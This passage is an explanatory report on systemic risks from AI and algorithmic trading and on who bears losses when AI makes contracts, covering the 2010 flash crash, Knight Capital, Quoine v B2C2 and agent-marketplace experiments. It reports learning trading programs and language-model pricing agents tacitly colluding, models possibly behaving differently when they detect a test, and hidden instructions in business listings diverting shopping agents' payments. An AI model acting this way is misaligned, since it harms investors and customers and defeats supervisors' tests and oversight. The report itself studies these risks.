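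2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers took the contracts at first.
3. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By then, outstanding orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.
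5. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money (2010). A trading program had sold faster as trading volume rose.

A rule of selling 9% of the volume should keep a seller from swamping the market if that volume reflects demand from many investors. For example, if many investors buy 50,000 contracts in a minute, the market can probably absorb another 4,500. But volume also reaches 50,000 when the same few traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves five times, and the program treated both kinds of volume alike.

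Most of the software involved seems to have worked as its designers intended. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. These traders often raced to take the last contracts available at the best price, which in a calm market only makes prices move slightly sooner. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that this habit made the crash worse but did not cause it.

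FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed, the fund manager the press identified as the seller, replied that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. That is fair for ordinary days, but the market was already under stress that afternoon, and an instruction to sell at any price was a poor choice. The crash is therefore strong evidence that ordinary systems can work badly together, but it does not show that every system involved was sound.

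The five-second pause worked before anyone understood the problem. It did not stop the original seller, whose program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and full findings from 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

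### Knight Capital

In August 2012, the broker Knight Capital missed one of its eight servers when it installed new software, and it lost $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers reused Power Peg's on-switch for a new feature. On the server that the update missed, the switch started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

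Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw huge positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen did not show the limit and no software enforced it. The system kept trading while they looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

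The loss brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors paid more than they should have and others less, but Knight bore most of the loss. The market survived one badly faulty system, and a simple check comparing outgoing with incoming orders could have caught the fault early.

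None of this software was opaque in the way a neural network is. A programmer could have read Power Peg and found the missing count, and the rule behind the flash crash fits in one sentence. In Knight's case, nobody read the right code in time. In the flash crash, reading any one program would not have been enough, because the fall came from the way many programs reacted to each other. Explainable models would make an investigation easier, but investigators would still have to work out how the models reacted to each other.

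### Twenty funds with the same model

Suppose that twenty funds own the same share, and that one fund's sale lowers the price by 0.5%. Each fund's model recommends selling on one day in 20. If the effects of the sales add up, the market looks very different depending on whether the funds use separate models or the same one:

| | Twenty independent models | The same model in all twenty funds |
|---|---|---|
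| Average number of funds selling per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which five or more funds sell | About 1 in 390 | 1 in 20 |
| Fall in price on those days | Usually 2.5% | 10% |

A fund that tests only its own model gets the same result in both markets. The model sells on one day in 20 and moves the price by 0.5%, so the fund has no reason to expect a 10% fall.

The models do not have to be identical to cause trouble. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is ρ, the number of funds selling varies from day to day by

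√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

times as much as it would if the n funds were independent. With twenty funds and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about 2.2 times as much.

The first fall can also trigger others. Some investors have standing orders to sell if a price drops far enough, and others have borrowed money and must sell to repay it. If every fall of 1% causes sales that lower the price by a further r%, the total fall is

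first fall / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, an initial 10% fall grows to 20%. If r reaches 1, selling keeps triggering more selling until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

Adding up the effects gives a fall of 10%, which is probably too pessimistic for a calm market. Studies of large orders often find that the effect on price grows roughly with the square root of order size, so selling twenty times as much would lower the price about 4.5 times as far, or 2.2%. But that pattern depends on there being buyers, and when most of them have withdrawn, as on 6 May 2010, the price may fall by more than 10%.

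Different models can also react together because they process the same news. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes a false post on X in April 2025. The post, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, then fell back when the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes part of the reaction to trading models but doesn't estimate how much, and people who believed the post would have bought shares too.

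### Trading programs that learn to collude

Competition between AI systems can also fail without a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several trading programs had access to an asset's true value. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a large group of investors bought less as the price rose, regardless of the asset's true value. A market maker set the price. The programs could not communicate and retained only the previous round's price and asset value. They still learned to earn more than they would have in a competitive market.

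A small example shows what they had to gain. Suppose an asset is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and every 1,000 shares that two informed traders buy raise the price they both pay by $1:

| Shares bought | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 by the first, 3,000 by the second | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
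| 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

Both traders do better if both buy less, but each has an incentive to buy more. Competition normally leads them to buy 4,000 shares each, which also brings the price closer to the asset's true value.

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each action it might take, the program keeps an estimate of the profit and updates it after trying the action:

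new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

The latest result includes the estimated future profit that follows from it. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The setting α determines how quickly old results lose influence on the estimates.

When there was little random trading and prices did not follow the asset's value closely, the programs learned to punish each other. In the example, a price of $107 instead of $106 shows that somebody bought too much. If the other trader then buys 4,000 shares in each of the next few rounds, the first trader gains $2,000 once and then loses $2,000 a round, so holding back is more profitable. Economists had described this strategy for human cartels in the 1980s, but the programs found it by trial and error.

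With a lot of random trading, a program can't tell from a price of $107 what the other trader did, so punishment can't work. The programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that random trades move the price up or down by $10. While the other trader buys 3,000 shares, buying 4,000 then earns either $60,000 or −$20,000, an average of $20,000. With α at 0.1, one bad result cuts the program's estimate from $20,000 to $16,000. If its estimate for buying 3,000 is still $18,000, it stops buying 4,000 and may never discover that it was only unlucky. After a good result, it would have kept buying 4,000, and later results would have corrected the estimate. Profits from bold strategies vary more, so programs abandon those strategies more often. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

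Reducing random trading can strengthen collusion that relies on punishment, because it makes punishment easier. It can also weaken collusion that arises when AI systems are misled by bad luck. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou and Goldstein explain that the victims also differ. Punishment strategies mainly take money from investors who pay little attention to an asset's value, such as some private investors who trade on price patterns. In noisy markets, people who trade at random lose most. Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate and trading harder.

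In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and these programs had none. That distinction may well matter to a court, but it matters less to an investor, who gets the same bad price with or without an agreement.

A more serious limitation is that this was a simulation of very simple programs, which its designers present as a proof of concept. All the programs used the same algorithm and settings, though Dou and Goldstein say this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also doubt that a trader would end the collusion by switching to a better algorithm, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. Real funds may switch anyway, since the first to upgrade could make a lot of money before its rivals caught up.

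Some evidence suggests that language models can do something similar. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had them set prices for competing companies in a simulated market, and the models soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. An inspector who examined one of these systems alone would see cautious trading or patient selling and would find no instruction to collude.

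### Whether language models follow the crowd

Other experiments suggest that language models could make markets calmer. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of the original finance professionals. Traders act one after another. Each gets a private clue about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and copying the others.

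Copying earlier traders is usually a mistake in this experiment, because the price already reflects their information. Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader's clue is right 70% of the time. After the first trader buys, the price rises from $50 to $70, because the purchase suggests that the trader's clue pointed to $100. If the second trader's clue points to $0, the two clues cancel out and the asset is worth $50 on average, so the second trader should sell at $70.

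The language models followed their own clues more often than the professionals had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But in versions of the experiment where copying was profitable, models told to maximise profit could be led to herd.

We can infer little from the experiment about funds that share a model, because every trader in it had a separate clue. Twenty copies of one model that read the same company report in effect share a single clue, so they could all sell without imitating one another.

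In a 2025 experiment by Thomas Henning and colleagues, language models traded an asset whose true value they could calculate, in a kind of market where people often create a bubble and then a crash. The models mostly kept the price near the true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. That similarity is harmless while the models are right, but it could be costly if they all misjudge something.

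Instructions also affect how models trade. In a market simulated by Alejandro Lopez-Lira in 2025, language models acted as bargain hunters, trend followers or market makers when told to, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Funds could therefore get different behaviour from the same model by changing its instructions, or similar behaviour from different models by giving them the same instructions. None of these experiments put real money at risk in a market under stress, and the models were all older than today's.

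### Official assessments

Official bodies broadly agree on the danger but not on whether present rules can contain it. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) is the most reassuring assessment. It comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. Cecchetti and colleagues judge that existing regulatory tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital or cash. Flash crashes have done limited damage so far, and risk managers' use of similar models is an old problem, since they learn from the same textbooks and buy their software from a few companies. But Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to make models even more alike and to spread fast reactions beyond high-frequency traders. They also accept that AI could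 change finance so much that regulators would have to start again.

The AFM is less sure that supervisors' current powers are enough. It warns that trading models can amplify each other even if every firm follows good practice, and asks whether supervisors should be able to intervene when interactions between models disrupt a market. Its study is exploratory and meant to start a debate.

In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. Such crashes would resemble the May 2010 crash more than the Knight Capital incident. Adrian also thinks that AI can make trading cheaper and prices more accurate in normal conditions, and that well-governed AI could make decisions more diverse.

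In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jón Daníelsson (2025) considers the choice every bank faces in a shock, whether to sell at once or hold on. If the shock is small, holding on or buying is best, and AI that does so will steady the market. If a crisis is coming, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so the best move is to work out what most others will do and do it first. Twenty accurate models could each predict that the others will sell, and all be right because each acted on its prediction. Daníelsson thinks AI could shorten such a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

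Daníelsson also argues that AI will have the least relevant data to draw on in a crisis, when people need it most. A typical country has a financial crisis about once in 43 years, so models have few to learn from, and each differs from the last. This is a strong argument against trusting a model in a crisis because it did well in calm markets. The argument that AI will make crises more frequent is weaker, because human traders have also panicked together many times.

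None of these assessments measures how similar the models in use are. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. Gong's framework is mostly theoretical, but it identifies what regulators would need to find out: how varied the models are, how directly their outputs lead to orders, and how much of this supervisors can see.

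### Trading halts

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for trading halts. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more frequent short pauses, each followed by an auction in which buyers and sellers submit orders before trading resumes. An auction gives slower investors time to notice that a price is too low. This could work even if twenty identical models still place sell orders after the pause, provided someone else wants to buy.

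Halts can also cause trouble. The pause in E-mini trading did not protect individual shares, which kept falling. The US later introduced automatic halts for single shares, and on 24 August 2015 these stopped trading in 471 shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. With so many prices missing, traders struggled to value funds that held those shares.

A known threshold for halting trading may speed up a fall, because investors hurry to sell before the market closes. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which prices became much more volatile as they neared one. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and China dropped the system. An AI trader could learn to sell early just as well as people do.

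Daníelsson points out that switching off the AI systems is harder than halting trading, since firms may depend on them to function. A central bank could instead promise in advance to lend or buy if prices fall by a set amount. A strategy that pays off only if prices fall further would then be pointless. Traders might take bigger gambles because they expect a rescue, so the terms would have to be unattractive. Neither halts nor rescues would address collusion, which can go on for years without a sudden fall in prices.

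### Disclosing shared models

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest labels showing customers when and how a financial product uses AI. A label might help someone choose a fund, but it would not show that nineteen other funds use the same model. Daníelsson's proposal is more useful here. Firms would report to the authorities which models they use, where they run them and what they use them for, along with major updates and incidents. Adrian also wants supervisors to map where AI strategies might move together.

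A list of the models that funds use is only a rough guide to how the funds will behave. In the earlier evidence on AI auditors, two models from apparently unconnected companies made nearly all the same mistakes. Conversely, two funds may use the same model but give it such different data and instructions that they rarely trade alike. Supervisors would learn more by comparing the funds' orders, especially on bad days. They should also keep the list confidential so that rivals can't use it to trade ahead of the funds.

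Disclosure could do harm if it led regulators to favour a short list of approved models. Each model might be excellent, and firms would feel safe choosing from the list, but the market would become less varied. Adrian warns against policies that push firms towards the same few suppliers.

### Simulating the whole market

Testing trading models together is the most direct way to find out how they behave together. Firms must already test their own algorithms, and the AFM wants these tests to cover the risk that many models act at once. Only a supervisor could test many firms' models together thoroughly, since no fund will show its model to a competitor.

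The Bank of England has tried something similar with people, in an exercise that ended in 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms an imaginary market shock and asked what they would do, then worked out the combined effect and asked them again. Comparing the answers revealed that some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not plan to lend to them, even though each firm's plan might have looked sensible alone.

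The exercise took well over a year. With AI systems, a supervisor could test thousands of shocks in a day. Daníelsson proposes links through which an authority's AI could query firms' AI systems about how they would respond, perhaps without the firms having to share their data. If 15 of 20 models sold in response to the same false headline, the supervisor could ask some of the firms to reduce their positions or change how their models use news. The supervisor could also have learning programs trade with each other for many rounds to see whether they start to collude.

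A simulation still needs an estimate of how far each sale moves the price, and the data are poorest for the crises that matter most. In the twenty-fund example, the same sales lower the price by 2.2% or 10%, depending on that estimate. Models might also behave differently if they detect a test, and an update could make last month's results worthless. A supervisor should not treat a good result as proof that the market is safe. A bad result is more informative because it identifies models that sell together, and the firms can confirm this by rerunning the same case.

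## Who is bound and who pays when AI makes a contract

Every trade is a contract, so when trading systems produce an absurd price, somebody has to decide whether the deal stands. The same problem can arise wherever AI helps to make contracts. AI can draft a document for a person to sign, accept terms as somebody's agent, or write the code of a smart contract that executes automatically. In each case, the terms can take effect without anyone understanding them. The law usually determines who is bound, but it often leaves the loss with whoever suffered it.

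### Signing an AI draft

Signing a contract normally binds people whether or not they have read it. In an English case from 1934, a café owner sued over a cigarette machine that did not work and lost because the small print, which she had not read, ruled out her claim. A manager who signs an AI-drafted contract without understanding it is normally bound too.

*Artificial Incompetence* (2026), an American law review note, argues that the "meeting of the minds" behind a valid contract does not readily apply when AI does all the contracting. Courts mostly judge agreement by what people said and did, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old ones. The judges held that the trainer could refuse the oats only if the farmer knew the trainer thought the contract promised old ones. It was not enough for the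 farmer to know that the trainer believed the oats were old. A company that misunderstands its own AI-drafted clause is in much the same position as the trainer.

Courts can also fill some gaps that nobody noticed. In the earlier example of a ten-year steel contract, the price index disappears and the agreement names no replacement. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Commercial Code then requires the buyer to pay a price that is reasonable at the time of delivery, provided both sides meant to be bound. A buyer who hoped to keep paying the last published price would probably lose, though perhaps only after an expensive dispute about what is reasonable. AI drafting may make such disputes harder to settle, because courts sometimes consult earlier drafts and emails to interpret an unclear clause, and those records may not exist if nobody discussed the clause.

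### Quoine v B2C2

When computers make the contract, no one may even know that it exists until afterwards. The best-known judgment on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which give other customers someone to trade with. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software bought and sold there automatically. In April 2017 this happened:

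1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency.
2. Over six days, the old offers ran out.
3. Quoine's platform calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
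4. B2C2's software also had too few offers from which to calculate a price. It fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.
5. The two programs made 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million, for 309 ether. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. It had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the courts held that the warning was not part of its agreement with B2C2. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake.

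In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term of a contract makes the contract void if the other side actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument. They held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work, which was not a mistake about the terms, and that B2C2 did not know about the mistake in any case.

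The majority decided what B2C2 knew by examining the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of its software. They asked whether, when he programmed it, he knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned before the trades.

Boonen had included the fallback price so that the software would keep running when it had no offers to read. He first set it very high, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He knew a trade at that price was possible but thought it unlikely, and had not considered in detail how it might happen. The judges called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. His email to Quoine the morning after the trades, about a "major" database breakdown, shows that he saw at once that something had gone wrong,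 but the contracts already existed.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that the majority's test left out the facts that normally reveal a mistake, such as the state of the market on the day. He would have asked what someone in Boonen's position would have thought on learning what had happened. Anyone would have seen a fundamental error, and nobody had yet relied on the trades.

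The majority replied that both sides had chosen a way of trading in which nobody gets a last look at the price. This gives traders the certainty they need to resell within seconds. But Mance's approach is less disruptive than it may seem, because he would have allowed cancellation only where it did not harm an innocent third party. An exchange can avoid the dispute by writing a clear cancellation rule. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, without asking what any programmer had known.

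### When the programmer foresaw no particular trade

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A neural network can also be deterministic, if its weights are fixed and nothing in it is random. But the judges added that such software does only what its programmer programmed it to do. This is less true of a neural network, whose developer may be as surprised by a trade as anyone else. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

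Suppose an employee at a fund mistakenly offers 10,000 shares at £1.50 each instead of £15, and a bank's AI agent buys them at once. The agent learned in training that sudden low offers are profitable, but its developer never thought about typing errors. If a court looks only for a programmer who foresaw such a mistake, it will find none, and the fund will lose £135,000. Under this test, the bank's profits would be safer if the developer understood less about what the agent had learned.

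A court could still reach a better result under this judgment. The majority held that a programmer has to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details. They also considered what the person running the program knew, up to the moment of the contract. If the bank's tests had shown that the agent made much of its money from other people's typing errors, and the bank used it anyway, a court could find that the bank knew about the errors and meant to profit from them. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge. A bank that never ran the tests might still avoid that finding, even though it was careless.

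The agent's notes could also be evidence, as GPT-4's were in the insider-trading simulation. If an agent writes that a price is an obvious mistake shortly before it buys, the bank has a record of what looks very much like knowledge of the mistake. Courts often attribute what employees know to their employer, but an AI agent is not an employee. Still, ignoring the notes would let a bank use software to exploit obvious mistakes that it could not exploit through a human trader.

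Mance's test is easier to apply to a learned system because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw. It works less well when a price is only somewhat unusual. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously an error, but a price 15% below the market could come from a mistake, a hurried seller or bad news the buyer hasn't heard.

### Chatbots, agents and the people behind them

A firm might try to avoid responsibility by arguing that its AI system acted on its own. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's staff later said he could not. The tribunal observed that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and rejected this argument (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*).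 It held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

This was a small-claims decision in one Canadian province, so it does not bind other courts. It also concerned misleading information about a fare rather than a contract the chatbot had made. But the reasoning is sound, since Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and was the only party that could correct it.

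The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. In those states, a customer whose AI agent buys trainers on terms that forbid returns can't escape those terms simply by saying that nobody read them.

The United Nations has proposed similar rules for the rest of the world. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, is a template that has legal force only in countries that adopt it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on whom a system's actions are attributed to. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

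Under Article 8, unless the parties agree otherwise, one side cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the side seeking to rely on it knew this or should have known. The rule would not help the fund whose employee typed the wrong price, because a person made that offer. If the fund's system had unexpectedly offered the shares at a tenth of their price, the fund would have a better chance under this rule than under the majority's test in Quoine, because the rule does not mention the programmer. But courts would still have to decide what a bank "should have known" when no one at the bank was watching.

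Firms can settle much of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could adopt, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. The institute published separate rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

### Whether people notice a bad bargain

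None of these rules protects people from an agent that negotiates badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what difference the agent makes. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with each other for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged their goods according to those deals.

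People with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse terms. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not clearly help, so people could not rely on tougher instructions to make up for a weaker model.

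Most people with the weaker agent, Haiku, do not seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings because the sample is so small. The true share who would prefer Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 78%. The participants were all Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and little money was at stake. A company buying steel would compare prices more carefully than someone selling ping-pong balls to a colleague, but it would have nothing to compare them with if it saw only its own agent's deals.

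Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested a wider range of agents in a simulated market at Microsoft. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others acted for the businesses. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as

benefit = value of a suitable purchase − price paid

An unsuitable purchase had no value. If a customer values a meal with live music at $20, an agent that finds one for $9 leaves the customer $11 better off, but an agent that buys an $8 meal at a restaurant without music leaves the customer $8 worse off.

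When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, two of the models came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

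Some agents were easy to manipulate. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to the descriptions of some businesses. These almost never affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The customers were invented, so the experiment cannot show whether real people would have noticed the manipulation. Newer models may also be harder to manipulate.

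A seller that lies about its awards to a buyer's AI agent may be committing fraud, and England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine. But a seller whose agent is simply a better negotiator has done nothing legally wrong, and a buyer who pays $24 instead of $19 has no claim. For people with weak agents, a way to compare prices will therefore be more useful than legal help.

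### Moonwell's $1.12 mistake

A smart contract may transfer the money before anyone can ask a court about the terms. Moonwell, a lending service run by smart contracts, lets customers deposit one cryptocurrency as security and borrow another. If the security loses too much value, anyone can repay some of the debt and take some of the security in return.

In February 2026 Moonwell changed the code that looked up the price of cbETH, a token that was worth about 1.12 ether. To find its price in dollars, the code should have multiplied by the price of ether:

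1.12 × about $1,960 = about $2,200

It left out the multiplication and valued the token at $1.12. Loans backed by cbETH then seemed to have almost no security behind them, and people and bots rushed to repay tiny amounts of debt and take the tokens. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which draws on Moonwell's own incident report, puts the service's unrecoverable loans at $1.8 million. According to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026), about 181 borrowers lost a total of $2.68 million, an average of nearly $15,000 each.

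A Moonwell contributor had submitted the faulty change, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. That does not prove AI caused the loss. Moonwell had lost almost $3.7 million three months earlier after a different pricing error, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still criticised the project. A simple rule rejecting any price 90% below the previous day's would have prevented this loss.

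If a court treated each seizure as a contract, Quoine's test might have the strange result that someone who took the tokens by hand had to return them while a bot's owner kept them. The person who saw the token priced at $1.12 and took it knew about the mistake at the time. The bot's owner may have been asleep, and may have written the bot months earlier for ordinary price falls.

The borrowers' best hope was Moonwell itself, whose team proposed a plan to compensate them. The team would calculate each borrower's loss as the value of the tokens taken minus the debt repaid. This is a sensible measure, but a plan of this kind only helps borrowers if the service has the money and is willing to pay.

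### Claims against developers and users

California has gone further than the tribunal in Moffatt. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore does not make them automatically liable, and opaque systems give them plenty of room to argue about what was foreseeable.

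The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter but covers fewer kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. This reduces the advantage a developer might gain from a system nobody can explain.

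But the directive covers only people, not companies, and only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It leaves purely financial loss to other laws, so losses caused by a trading agent or a defective clause will usually fall outside it. One reason for the limit is that financial losses can spread widely. When an AI system breaks a machine, the loss falls on the machine's owner, but when it misprices a widely traded bond, thousands of investors may lose money, as may their creditors and suppliers. A developer liable to all of them without having been careless could not estimate or insure the risk. People can also divide up financial risks by contract, whereas a pedestrian can't negotiate with a carmaker. The European Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

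This limit on liability affects how carefully firms check contracts. In the earlier example, an undetected error costs £50,000 in total, of which the firm bears £10,000. Suppose the other party to the contract bears £25,000 and its suppliers and employees bear £15,000. The other party normally can't recover its loss from the firm, because it signed the contract too and a badly designed clause is not a broken promise. The suppliers and employees have no contract with the firm, and English courts rarely let people in that position sue for purely financial loss. The firm therefore still has no financial reason to pay for a review.

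The other party does have a reason to review the contract itself. With a 1% chance of losing £25,000, it loses £250 on average, so it would gain by paying £200 for a review. Contract law works reasonably well when both sides can protect themselves like this, but badly when the other side is a consumer, or a small company that has handed its own review to an AI system that tends to miss the same problems.

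### Suppliers' contracts and insurance

A firm that loses money because of an AI tool can try to recover it from the supplier, but the contract often limits the claim. Suppose a drafting tool costs £20,000 a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a missing clause costs the firm £2 million, it can recover at most 1% of its loss. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026) reports that suppliers have become more reluctant to accept terms that customers used to get routinely, such as unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality. It also finds that many suppliers cannot answer even basic questions about their own products.

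Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that few had terms specific to AI. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes an industry that is rethinking its contracts because the generic disclaimers of two years ago are no longer adequate. Both may be right, because Bloomberg Law counted publicly filed agreements, some of them more than three years old, while Morgan Lewis has its clients' latest negotiations in mind. If a contract has no AI terms, the customer can still rely on its ordinary promises about quality, and its ordinary limits on liability still apply. But a promise that software will "perform as described" is hard to enforce if nobody has described how often the AI system may be wrong.

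Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss, but insurers have started to exclude losses involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley had already drawn up a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A firm may discover only after a loss that its policy no longer covers work it has handed to AI.

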